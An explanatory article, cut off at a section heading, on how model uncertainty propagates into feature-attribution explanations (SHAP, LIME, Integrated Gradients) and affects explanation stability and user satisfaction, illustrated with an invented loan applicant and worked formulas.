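# How Model Uncertainty Affects the Consistency of AI Explanations and User Satisfaction

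## What are model uncertainty, attribution explanations and user satisfaction?

Explainable AI is a field that tries to show people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. It matters most when someone has to act on the output, such as a doctor reading a diagnosis or a bank clerk deciding on a loan. Much of the field works with attributions, which are explanations that score how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. A separate field, uncertainty quantification, tries to measure how much people should trust the prediction. A practical question connecting the two fields is whether an explanation also becomes unreliable when the model has little basis for its prediction, and whether users notice or care.

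In an invented example, a bank uses a model with four features to estimate the probability that an applicant will default. For one applicant, Ana, the model's prediction is 30%. Below the prediction, the clerk's screen shows the attribution as a bar chart of each feature's contribution: debt +11 percentage points, credit score +8, income −3, and years in the current job +2.

### Two sources of doubt about the 30%

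Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. A person might give even odds on whether a coin will land heads or tails and on whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic because a dictionary would resolve it, while uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric because nothing settles the outcome in advance. Ana's prediction has both kinds. Among people with exactly her debt, score, income and job history, some default and some repay, and a model that uses only those four features cannot distinguish them. The bank may also have seen very few such people, in which case the 30% estimate could be far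 off.

Researchers often estimate the epistemic part by checking how much equally plausible models disagree. To build an ensemble, the bank trains the same kind of model several times, from different random starting points or on different resamples of its data, and compares the predictions for Ana. For neural networks, Monte Carlo dropout is an alternative that takes less computation. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units during training. If the bank leaves it on afterwards and runs Ana's data through fifty times, it gets fifty slightly different predictions from a single trained network. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, class both as approximate ways of sampling from the models that fit the data.

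Entropy turns the disagreement into a number. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ it is $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is zero bits when $p$ is 0 or 1 and one bit, the maximum, at 50%. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, use a common recipe for an ensemble of $K$ models with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_K$ and average $\bar p$:

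$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \text{epistemic}$$

The epistemic part is the total minus the members' average entropy. Suppose two members both give Ana 30%. The total is 0.88 bits and each member's entropy is also 0.88, so the epistemic part is zero. Now suppose one member gives her 5% and the other 55%. The average is still 30%, so a clerk who sees only that figure cannot tell the two cases apart. The total is also still 0.88 bits, but the members' entropies average only 0.64, which leaves 0.24 bits of epistemic uncertainty.

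The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clean than the arithmetic suggests. Aleatoric uncertainty, though called "irreducible", can shrink if the bank collects a fifth feature, as both Hüllermeier and Waegeman and *JUCAL* (2026) point out. Conversely, *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case where more data from the same source never reduces the epistemic part, but a single observation obtained in a different way removes it. A bank that never lends below a certain credit score is in roughly this position with the applicants it rejects.

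Researchers disagree even about how to define epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a position paper on language-model agents, describes a problem that also applies to Ana's case. Suppose training has narrowed the candidates to two models, one giving her a 100% chance of default and the other 0%. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its highest if it is measured by how much the models disagree, but close to zero if it is measured by how many plausible models are left.

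Practical estimates also have problems. With an ensemble of five image classifiers, Aldomà and colleagues found that the epistemic estimate rose along with the aleatoric one, so the two estimates may not separate the two sources of uncertainty. They also showed that an ensemble can miss a problem completely if all its members are confidently wrong in the same way, because a low epistemic score means only that the models agree.

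Calibration is a separate property that describes how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If the model is well calibrated, about 30% of the applicants it gives a 30% risk of default should go on to default. For these applicants, it predicts "will repay" with 70% confidence, and that prediction should be right about 70% of the time. Calibration can only be measured over a group of predictions, so the bank can't check it from Ana's case alone. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful, since a model that gives every applicant the bank's average default rate is perfectly calibrated but can't tell applicants apart.

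Stated confidence is different from all of these. It is the certainty that the screen shows the clerk, as a number or in words like "fairly sure", and a designer can set it higher or lower than anything the model computed.

### Where the scores come from

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, starts from a baseline: the average prediction when none of Ana's features are known, here 12%. It then fills in her features one at a time and records how far the expected prediction moves at each step. The order matters when features overlap. Filling in debt before credit score might add 14 points, and filling it in afterwards only 8, because a poor credit score already reflects some of the debt. SHAP averages over all possible orders (24 of them for four features), which gives debt its +11. The scores obey a strict accounting rule,

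$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i,$$

where $f(x)$ is the prediction, $\phi_0$ the baseline and $\phi_i$ the score of feature $i$ out of $M$. In other words, the scores sum to the prediction minus the baseline: 11 + 8 − 3 + 2 = 18, and 30 − 12 = 18. Lundberg and Lee show that only one set of scores satisfies this rule together with two further conditions: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. Exact computation gets expensive quickly, since each extra feature doubles the number of feature subsets, so the versions of SHAP that work on any model estimate the scores from a sample.

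LIME fits a simple model around one prediction. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe how the method makes many random variants of the input, runs the original model on each, weights the variants by how close they are to the input, and fits a linear equation that uses only a few features. The equation's coefficients become the scores. The method assumes that a complicated model is nearly linear near the input. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that where this assumption fails, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. Faithfulness is how well an explanation identifies what drives the model's output. LIME's scores also need not obey SHAP's accounting rule, because LIME weights the variants heuristically.

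Gradient methods need a model with usable slopes, which in practice mostly means a neural network. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly, and multiplying it by the feature's value gives a quick score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how this can fail with a function of one feature, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. It climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the feature gets no credit, although it is responsible for the entire rise. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, picks a baseline input $x'$, moves in a straight line from there to the real input, and adds up the gradients along the way:

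$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the flat example, the average slope between 0 and 2 is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the full rise in the output. These scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. SHAP's scores add up in the same way, except that here the baseline is an input somebody chose. For pictures it is usually a black image, while for Ana someone has to decide which values represent a blank applicant.

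The methods can give different answers even when nothing is random and the model is fully known. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, while the Shapley average behind SHAP splits it equally. They call the choice between the methods "somewhat subjective", which seems fair. So if SHAP and Integrated Gradients produce different charts for Ana, that alone doesn't show that her prediction is uncertain.

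### How a chart can change, and how to measure it

Explanation stability is how little an explanation changes when the input or trained model changes slightly, or when the random seed changes. Each kind of change is a separate test, and a method can be stable under one but not another.

The test across similar inputs changes the applicant. If Ana's income were one percent higher, her chart should look much the same. Zhu and colleagues measure this with a ratio taken from earlier work,

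$$L(x) = \max_{\tilde x \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(\tilde x)\rVert}{\lVert x - \tilde x\rVert},$$

which compares how far the scores move with how far the input moved and keeps the worst case. The recommended set-up draws 30 neighbours within a distance of 0.1. A high value is not always the explanation's fault: if the model really does have a sharp threshold near Ana's income, a faithful chart ought to jump there.

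The test across retrained models keeps Ana's data fixed and retrains the model with a new seed or a resampled dataset. Two models can both give her 30% while one relies mainly on debt and the other on income. Förster, Hagn and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI*, a review of 92 papers, note that even transparent models, such as shallow decision trees and linear models, can yield different but equally plausible explanations, depending on the training data and settings. Of the three tests, this one is closest to epistemic uncertainty because both concern variation across plausible models. The test looks at how much the explanations vary, whereas epistemic uncertainty is about the predictions.

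The test across reruns keeps Ana and the model fixed and repeats only the explanation method. LIME draws new random variants each time, so her bars may shift from one run to the next. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the procedure as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Drawing more variants should reduce the problem, and Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline and step count does not have it. Variation across reruns comes from the explanation method, so it is poor evidence about how uncertain the model is.

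Explanation uncertainty is the spread of the attributions across plausible inputs, plausible models or repeated runs. A small spread does not imply that the attributions are faithful to the model, because a program that printed the same chart for every applicant would have no spread.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 of them thought that the raw scores of different explanation methods were not comparable. The data scientists looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Top-$k$ feature agreement measures the first of these. It is the fraction of the $k$ features with the largest scores, ignoring sign, that two charts have in common. Kendall's tau, a standard statistic for comparing rankings, uses every pair of features. It subtracts the number of pairs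 that the two charts put in opposite orders from the number they put in the same order, then divides by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1.

Ana's original chart ranks debt first, then credit score, income and years in job. The table compares it with two alternatives.

| Alternative chart, largest score first | Top-2 agreement | Pairs in same / opposite order | Kendall's tau |
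|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, income, credit score, years in job | 1/2 = 0.5 | 5 / 1 | 0.67 |
| Credit score, debt, years in job, income | 2/2 = 1 | 4 / 2 | 0.33 |

Top-2 agreement is higher for the chart that begins with credit score, while tau is higher for the one that begins with debt. Whether a study finds explanations stable can therefore depend partly on its choice of measure. It can also depend on $k$, since top-4 agreement is always perfect when there are only four features. Neither measure accounts for sign, so debt could count against Ana in one chart and in her favour in another without changing either score. Krishna and colleagues propose a separate sign agreement measure for that.

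The uncertainty of an attribution is how much a score could vary. For example, debt adds 11 points to Ana's risk, but anywhere from 4 to 18 across retrained models. An attribution of uncertainty, by contrast, explains why the model is unsure. Most of Ana's 0.24 bits of epistemic uncertainty might come from her having started her job three weeks ago, which is rare in the bank's records. SHAP can produce this second kind of explanation if the analyst has it explain the entropy instead of the default probability. *Concerning Uncertainty* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 46 papers, also distinguishes explaining a model's confidence from assessing how reliable an explanation is. A system can offer either without the other, and an explanation of why the model is unsure can itself be unstable.

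### What users feel and what they do

Trust is a user's belief that the system is dependable, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does with the advice, such as following it or betting on it. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) treats them as two basic questions: do you trust the machine's outputs, and would you follow its advice? In answering the second, users only predict their behaviour. To observe reliance, a researcher has to watch whether the clerk refuses Ana the loan. Trust and reliance can differ, for instance when bank policy obliges a sceptical clerk to follow the model. Ribeiro and colleagues also distinguish trusting one prediction from trusting the model as a whole.

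Satisfaction is a user's rating of how well the system or its explanation meets their needs. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define satisfaction with an explanation more narrowly, as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. "Feel" is the important word, since people can be satisfied with an understanding that is patchy or wrong. Their Explanation Satisfaction Scale has eight statements, which users rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly):

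1. From the explanation, I understand how the system works.
2. The explanation is satisfying.
3. It has sufficient detail.
4. It seems complete.
5. It tells me how to use the system.
6. It is useful to my goals.
7. It shows me how accurate the system is.
8. It lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the system.

Hoffman and colleagues began with nine items and asked 35 people at a research meeting how essential each one was. They dropped a statement about irrelevant details, which many found confusing. The scale's items vary together consistently, as measured by Cronbach's alpha (0.86). The evidence that the scale separates good explanations from bad ones is weaker, because only eight volunteers took part in that test and the difference, though large, was only marginally significant. The mean score for good explanations was 42.75, but eight items scored up to 5 can total at most 40,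 so either the scoring differed from the final version or the report contains an error.

The scale is still in use. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) gave participants all eight items, and *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used a German translation alongside a separate trust questionnaire. Using separate instruments is sensible, but the wording still builds in some correlation between satisfaction and trust, because items 7 and 8 of the satisfaction scale cover accuracy and trust.

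### The proposed chain

Hoffman and colleagues hypothesised that good, satisfying explanations give users a better mental model of the system, and that this in turn leads to appropriate trust and better performance. Adding model uncertainty at the front produces a longer chain, and each link is a claim that could be false:

1. Where plausible models disagree about a prediction, they also disagree about the reasons for it, so the attributions are less stable.
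2. The instability reaches the user. A clerk who sees one chart for Ana, once, has nothing to compare it with. It takes a second chart, a similar applicant or an error bar to reveal the problem.
3. Users who notice the inconsistency are less satisfied with the explanation and trust the system less.
4. Lower trust changes reliance, ideally on the predictions that deserve it.

If a system displays its confidence, users don't have to infer it from the explanation. A clerk who reads "30%, but I'm not sure" knows that the estimate is uncertain, which may affect both how much the clerk trusts the system before an error and how readily the clerk forgives it afterwards.

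Förster and colleagues found that researchers have mostly studied uncertainty in data, models, explanation methods and people in isolation, so the evidence for each link between them usually comes from different systems and users. It is also unclear whether uncertainty raises or lowers satisfaction. An error bar on Ana's debt score might lower the rating on item 4 by making the chart seem less complete, but raise the rating on item 8 by helping the clerk judge when to trust the model.

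## How does a model's uncertainty pass into its explanations?

An attribution method computes its scores from an input and a trained model. If either is uncertain, so are the scores, and standard error propagation can estimate by how much. This analysis only partly supports the idea that uncertain predictions have unstable explanations. An uncertain prediction does make the scores vary, but their ranking can stay the same. The ranking can also change often from one model to the next even when the prediction barely changes.

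### The first-order rule

Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, treat an explanation as a function $e$ of the input $x$ and the model's weights $\omega$, which are the numbers that training sets. For the bank's model, $e$ has four outputs, the four bars on Ana's chart. Suppose the weights are off by a small random amount $\Delta$ that averages zero. Near the trained weights, the bars move roughly in proportion:

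$$e(x,\omega+\Delta) \;\approx\; e(x,\omega) + J\Delta$$

Here $J$, the Jacobian, is a table of sensitivities with one row per bar and one column per weight. Each entry is the rate at which a bar changes as a weight changes. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the weight errors, with their variances on the diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. The term $e(x,\omega)$ is constant, so all the variation comes from $J\Delta$:

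$$\mathrm{Cov}(e) \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\big[J\Delta\Delta^\top J^\top\big] \;=\; J\Sigma J^\top$$

With one bar and one weight, if raising the weight by 0.1 adds 2 points to the debt bar, the sensitivity is 20. If the weight has a standard deviation of 0.2, the bar's variance is 20 × 0.04 × 20 = 16, so its standard deviation is 4 points. Adding a second weight with the same sensitivity and standard deviation doubles the variance to 32 if the two weights' errors are independent, but reduces it to zero if the errors are always equal and opposite. The correlations in $\Sigma$ can therefore matter as much as the variances.

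The rule for noisy inputs is the same, except that $J$ holds the sensitivities to the inputs and $\Sigma$ describes the input noise. Chiaburu and colleagues regard weight noise as an approximation of epistemic uncertainty, because it imitates the differences between models trained on the same data. Input noise captures part of aleatoric uncertainty.

To compare methods, they reduce the covariance matrix $\Sigma_e$ of the explanation to one number, the Mean Uncertainty in the Explanation:

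$$\mathrm{MUE} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_e)}{m\,\lVert e\rVert^2}$$

The trace $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_e)$ is the sum of the scores' variances, $m$ is the number of scores and $\lVert e\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared scores. If each of Ana's four bars had a standard deviation of 4 points, the MUE would be 64 / (4 × 198), or about 0.08. The MUE is divided by $\lVert e\rVert^2$, so the same noise on bars a tenth as long would make it a hundred times larger. The trace leaves out the covariances, so the MUE is the same whether two scores rise together or one rises as the other falls.

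### Three patterns in the tests

Chiaburu and colleagues compared the rule with simulation on two small neural networks. One classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the other predicts cars' fuel economy from the nine features of the Auto MPG dataset. To simulate the uncertainty, they added random noise many times, recomputed the explanation each time and measured the spread. To apply the rule, they estimated $J$ by slightly changing one input or weight at a time. They used ten noise levels, with standard deviations from 0.000001 to 0.5, and averaged the results over ten random samples from each dataset.

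They tested five attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input, Saliency, Guided Backprop and Occlusion. Saliency uses the gradient alone, while Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. Guided Backprop is a variant of Saliency that drops negative signals on the way back through the network. Occlusion blanks out part of the input and records how much the output changes.

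With noise in the weights, the rule matched the simulation for every method, both datasets and all noise levels. With noise in the inputs, the outcome depended on the method and the dataset:

| Method | Auto MPG | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Rule matches simulation | Rule matches simulation |
| Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients | Rule matches simulation | Plateau |
| Saliency, Guided Backprop | Variance stays near zero for small noise | Plateau |

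A match means that the explanation's variance grew in proportion to the noise variance, at the rate the rule gives. A plateau means that the explanation's variance stopped falling once the noise dropped below a certain level, while the rule's estimate kept shrinking towards zero.

The clean result for weight noise came from an easy test. Chiaburu and colleagues perturbed only the final layer, which has 64 weights in the fuel-economy network and 640 in the digit network. That layer takes a weighted sum of the last hidden units, so most of these attributions are close to linear in the weights and a linear rule can approximate them with little error. Noise in the earlier layers would have been a harder test. They also gave every weight independent noise of the same size, whereas real training can leave strongly correlated errors. The agreement confirms the algebra, but it is much weaker evidence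 about the uncertainty that real training leaves behind. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists a principled way of carrying training uncertainty into attributions as an open problem.

### Why kinks produce zeros and plateaus

Both networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs computes a function made of linear pieces. The output is continuous, but its slope jumps at the borders between pieces, called kinks, and is constant within each piece.

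A function with a single kink can reproduce all three patterns. One example is $f(a,b)=\max(0,a-b)$ with independent noise of small variance $\sigma^2$ added to both inputs. The table gives the resulting variance of the score for $a$.

| Method | At (2, 1), away from the kink | At (1, 1), on the kink |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gradient × Input | $\sigma^2$ | about 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | $\sigma^2$ | about 0.25 |
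| Occlusion, setting $a$ to 0 | $2\sigma^2$ | $0.68\sigma^2$ |

At (2, 1) the slope with respect to $a$ is 1, and a little noise does not change it, so the gradient has no variance. Gradient × Input multiplies that slope by $a$, which is noisy, so it does vary. At (1, 1), even tiny noise puts the point on the side with slope 1 half the time and on the side with slope 0 the other half, so the gradient's variance stays at 0.25 as the noise shrinks. Occlusion compares outputs instead of slopes, so its variance shrinks with the noise at both points. The left column resembles the Auto MPG results and the right column the MNIST results.

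Chiaburu and colleagues also removed the ReLU activation from the digit network, and the plateaus disappeared. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients then followed the rule, while the variance of Saliency and Guided Backprop dropped to zero. It is unclear why the plateaus had persisted at a noise level of one millionth, since this requires the image to lie almost exactly on a kink. The large blank areas in MNIST images, where pixels have the same value, might put many hidden units at such a point, but the experiments did not test this.

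An explanation can have zero variance even when the prediction is uncertain. For example, noise in a car's recorded features changes its predicted fuel economy, but the Saliency chart stays the same as long as the inputs stay within one linear piece of the model, where the slope is constant.

How much kinks matter depends on the network. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) attributes the noisy look of plain gradient explanations to the sharp transitions in ReLU networks, which sometimes rely on individual pixels. Many newer networks use activation functions without kinks, such as GELU and SiLU, which *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the norm in modern architectures. The slope of these networks can't jump, but it can still change a lot over a short distance.

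### Noise from the explanation method itself

Chiaburu and colleagues saw similar plateaus with LIME and with KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model. These plateaus come from random sampling, which stays just as random when the input noise shrinks to zero. LIME randomly generates variants of the input. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes KernelSHAP as fitting a weighted regression over subsets of the features and replacing the features outside each subset with values from a background dataset. In practice, KernelSHAP usually samples both the subsets and the background rows.

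Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023), in *Explaining the Uncertain*, separate the two sources of variance mathematically. They work with Gaussian processes, models that give a probability distribution over possible prediction functions instead of a single function. Shapley values are weighted sums of the model's expected outputs when only some features are known. Ana's four features have 16 subsets, so her scores are $\phi = Av$, where $v$ lists the 16 outputs and $A$ is a fixed table of weights. If $V$ is the covariance matrix of those outputs, the covariance of the scores is $AVA^\top$. This has the same form as $J\Sigma J^\top$, but it is exact, because Shapley values are linear in $v$. When there are too many subsets to evaluate and the method samples some of them, Chau and colleagues add a second term:

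$$\mathrm{Cov}(\phi) = \underbrace{AVA^\top}_{\text{model uncertainty}} + \text{ sampling uncertainty}$$

They illustrated the difference between sampling uncertainty and model uncertainty on California house prices by varying the shares of training data and subsets used. Their estimate of sampling uncertainty was about the same for every feature, while model uncertainty varied. More data and more subsets generally reduced both, but sampling uncertainty fell more.

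In some experiments, the explanation method's sampling causes little of the variation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports a variance of 0.007 across KernelSHAP runs on one model, compared with 0.145 across different models. For TreeSHAP, an exact version of SHAP for tree models, the variance across runs was zero. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) ran KernelSHAP 20 times on a single neural network trained on breast cancer data, with 50 background rows each time. They called a pair of features unstable if its order flipped more than 10% of the time. Rerunning the explanation made 11% of the pairs unstable, whereas training 20 different networks made 87% unstable. With 200 background rows, the share from rerunning fell to 4%.

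Dataset size can affect whether retraining the model or redrawing SHAP's background data causes more disagreement between explanations. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, compared retraining the model with redrawing 100 background rows for a fixed model. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, German Credit (988 people) and Diabetes (392), while redrawing the background caused more on the two large ones, each with about 45,000 people. This makes sense because more training data makes retrained models more alike but doesn't reduce the variation from drawing only 100 background rows.

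The effect can change even which feature ranks first. On one of the large datasets, Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues explained a fixed neural network five times for each borrower. The top-ranked feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons, against 4.4% on German Credit and 5.9% on Diabetes. Give Me Some Credit has only ten features, and the budget covered every subset of them, so the disagreement probably comes from the background rows. Increasing the background to 1,600 rows reduced how often the top three features differed, from 49% of comparisons to 19%.

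*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) uses significance tests to address the same noise. For more than a quarter of inputs, the tests could not confirm at the 5% level which feature had the largest Shapley value.

An analyst who sees Ana's chart change after retraining needs to compare that change with the variation from rerunning the explanation on a fixed model.

### What the sum rule forces

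SHAP scores sum to the prediction minus the baseline, so the uncertainty of a prediction is tied to that of its scores. If the baseline is fixed, the variance of the prediction equals the variance of that sum, which is the sum of all entries in the scores' covariance matrix. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) prove this for any attribution method whose scores sum to the output in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*.

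A lower bound follows in one step. Twice the covariance of two scores is never more than the sum of their variances. Adding this up over all pairs of the $M$ features gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \sum_{i,j}\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_i,\phi_j) \;\le\; M\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(\phi_i), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(\phi_i) \;\ge\; \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{M}.$$

In words, the total variance of the scores is at least the variance of the prediction divided by the number of features.

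Take the two ensemble members that gave Ana 5% and 55%. Their predictions have a standard deviation of 25 points, so a variance of 625. Spread over four features, the scores' total variance must be at least 156, and at least one bar must have a standard deviation of 6.25 points or more. The bound is reached when all four bars move together by the same amount, with the baseline fixed at 12%:

| Model | Debt | Credit score | Income | Years in job | Prediction |
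|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member giving 5% | +4.75 | +1.75 | −9.25 | −4.25 | 5% |
| Average | +11 | +8 | −3 | +2 | 30% |
| Member giving 55% | +17.25 | +14.25 | +3.25 | +8.25 | 55% |

Even in this mildest case, income counts in Ana's favour in one model and against her in the other. Its bar is the longest in the first chart and the shortest in the last. But the clerk would get the same order in all three rows by ranking the features from most positive to most negative. The bound guarantees only that the scores change, so their order may stay the same.

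The bound assumes a fixed baseline, but SHAP's usual baseline, the average prediction, can change with retraining. If a retrained model added 5 points to every applicant's risk, Ana's prediction would rise to 35% and the baseline to 17%, but her chart would not change. Strictly, the bound applies to the variance of the prediction minus the baseline. It also doesn't cover LIME, which has no sum rule.

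### A certain prediction with an unstable ranking

Scores can vary a great deal while the prediction hardly changes, because an error in one score can cancel an error in another. The converse of the bound is therefore false.

The following example is constructed to show this. A classifier's logit, the log-odds that it converts into a probability, is $2w_1+2w_2$. Both features have the value 2 and the baseline input is zero. In a linear model like this one, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input all give the same scores, $2w_1$ and $2w_2$. Across plausible models the weights are normally distributed with means of 1.0 and 0.6 and standard deviations of 0.5, and their correlation is $\rho$. The sensitivities are both 2, so the first-order rule, which is exact here, gives

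$$J\Sigma J^\top = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.25\rho\\0.25\rho&0.25\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&\rho\\\rho&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The scores average 2.0 and 1.2, and each has a standard deviation of 1 whatever the correlation. The logit is their sum, with variance $2+2\rho$. The ranking depends on the gap between the scores, which averages 0.8 and has variance $2-2\rho$. The top feature changes when the gap falls below zero, which happens with probability $\Phi\big(-0.8/\sqrt{2-2\rho}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

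| Correlation of the weights | Standard deviation of the logit | Lower bound on the scores' total variance | Actual total variance | Chance that the top feature changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 2 | 34% |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.0 | 2 | 29% |
| +0.9 | 1.95 | 1.9 | 2 | 4% |

The average logit of 3.2 corresponds to a probability of 96%. With a correlation of −0.9, the probability ranges only from 94% to 97% within one standard deviation of the average logit, yet about a third of the models rank the other feature first. With a correlation of +0.9, the probability ranges from 78% to 99%, yet the ranking almost never changes. Ranking by size and ignoring the sign, as many studies do, raises the 4% chance to 8% but doesn't change the other two figures after rounding. Dividing the logit by a constant, a common way to improve calibration, would shrink the gap and its noise by the same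 factor, so none of these chances would change.

This happens because, for any two scores, the variance of their sum plus the variance of their difference equals twice the total of their variances, which here is always 4. If the scores are equally noisy, the less the prediction varies, the more the gap must vary. The MUE uses only the trace, so it is 0.18 in all three rows and does not reflect this tradeoff.

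The example also shows how the uncertainty of an attribution differs from an attribution of uncertainty. With a correlation of −0.9, each feature's score has a variance of 1, but if SHAP explained the logit's variance of 0.2 instead of the logit, it would assign 0.1 to each feature. Chau and colleagues prove that the two quantities differ in general. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) notes that they coincide only under specific constraints, but still uses the variance of each feature's score as its attribution of uncertainty. In this example, that method would assign a total of 2 to a prediction whose variance is 0.2.

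Strong negative correlations are common when features overlap. In ordinary linear regression with two features that have a correlation of 0.9, the errors in their estimated weights have a correlation of −0.9. The model can rely mostly on either feature, so retraining shifts weight from one to the other while the prediction stays the same. In the breast cancer data, two measurements of tumour size have a correlation of 0.98, and Caraker and colleagues found that their order of importance flipped in 48% of comparisons between retrained tree models. But another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, flipped in only 2% of comparisons because one feature was clearly more important.

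Caraker and colleagues checked the formula behind the table's last column on 1,325 pairs of correlated features from six datasets. In the formula, the chance of a flip depends on the ratio of the average gap to its standard deviation. For ratios between 0.5 and 1, the formula gave 22.7% and the actual rate was 22.9%. For ratios between 1.28 and 1.96, both were 5.3%. For ratios below 0.5, the formula gave 40%, but the features flipped only 18% of the time. The row with a correlation of −0.9 has a ratio of 0.41, so its 34% might be too high. They tested importance averaged over many inputs, and a single person's chart may behave differently.

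Algebra alone can't show how often real models resemble the top row of the table and how often the bottom one. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) found that, on four tabular datasets, explanations tended to be less stable when epistemic uncertainty was higher.

### Predictions near the baseline

The ratio of gap to noise also explains why some ordinary predictions have fragile charts. When a prediction is close to the baseline, its scores must add up to nearly zero, so either all the scores are small or large positive and negative scores cancel out.

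When scores are small, the gaps between them are also small, so noise can more easily change their order. Ana's two longest bars, +11 and +8, are 3 points apart. If the noise in that gap has a standard deviation of 3 points, they swap places 16% of the time. Suppose another applicant, Ben, has a predicted risk of exactly 12%, with bars of +1.1, +0.8, −1.2 and −0.7. The same noise would swap his debt and credit score bars 46% of the time, even though his prediction is more certain than Ana's by entropy (0.53 bits compared with 0.88).

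Large scores that cancel each other are a problem mainly when the chart ranks bars by length. If debt adds 11 points and income subtracts 11, their directions are clear, but which one ranks as most important is arbitrary. With more features, one can still clearly rank first, as when a bar of +12 offsets three bars of −4.

This argument holds only if the noise does not shrink along with the scores, and that depends on the source of the noise. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. For an applicant close to the average, an error in the weight has little effect, so the noise shrinks along with the score. An error in the average, caused by an unrepresentative sample of background rows, shifts the score by the same amount for every applicant. Sampling noise is therefore a particular problem for charts near the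 baseline.

Hwang and colleagues' results fit this account. They kept the model fixed, redrew the background rows, and compared explanations of confident predictions (above 90% or below 10%) with those of uncertain ones (between 40% and 60%). Explanations of confident predictions were generally steadier, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset they were less steady for several types of model. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in that dataset ran into serious repayment trouble, so a prediction of 5% is both confident and close to the average. Hwang and colleagues likewise point to small gaps between small scores, although they did not measure the gaps for individual borrowers.

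A prediction far from the baseline doesn't guarantee a stable chart either. One German Credit applicant had a 94% predicted chance of being a bad risk, compared with a rate of about 30% in the dataset. No feature made that applicant's top three in more than three of five runs. Four features had median scores between 0.038 and 0.055, close enough for the noise to reorder them. The case was unusual, since the median applicant had three features that made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

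## Do uncertain predictions get less stable explanations in practice?

On tabular data, small changes to a model's inputs usually change the explanations more when the predictions are more uncertain. The link is strong on some datasets and nearly absent on others, and some of the published evidence would look much the same if there were no link. The evidence for text is less clear, partly because researchers there have measured different things.

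### A test on four tabular datasets

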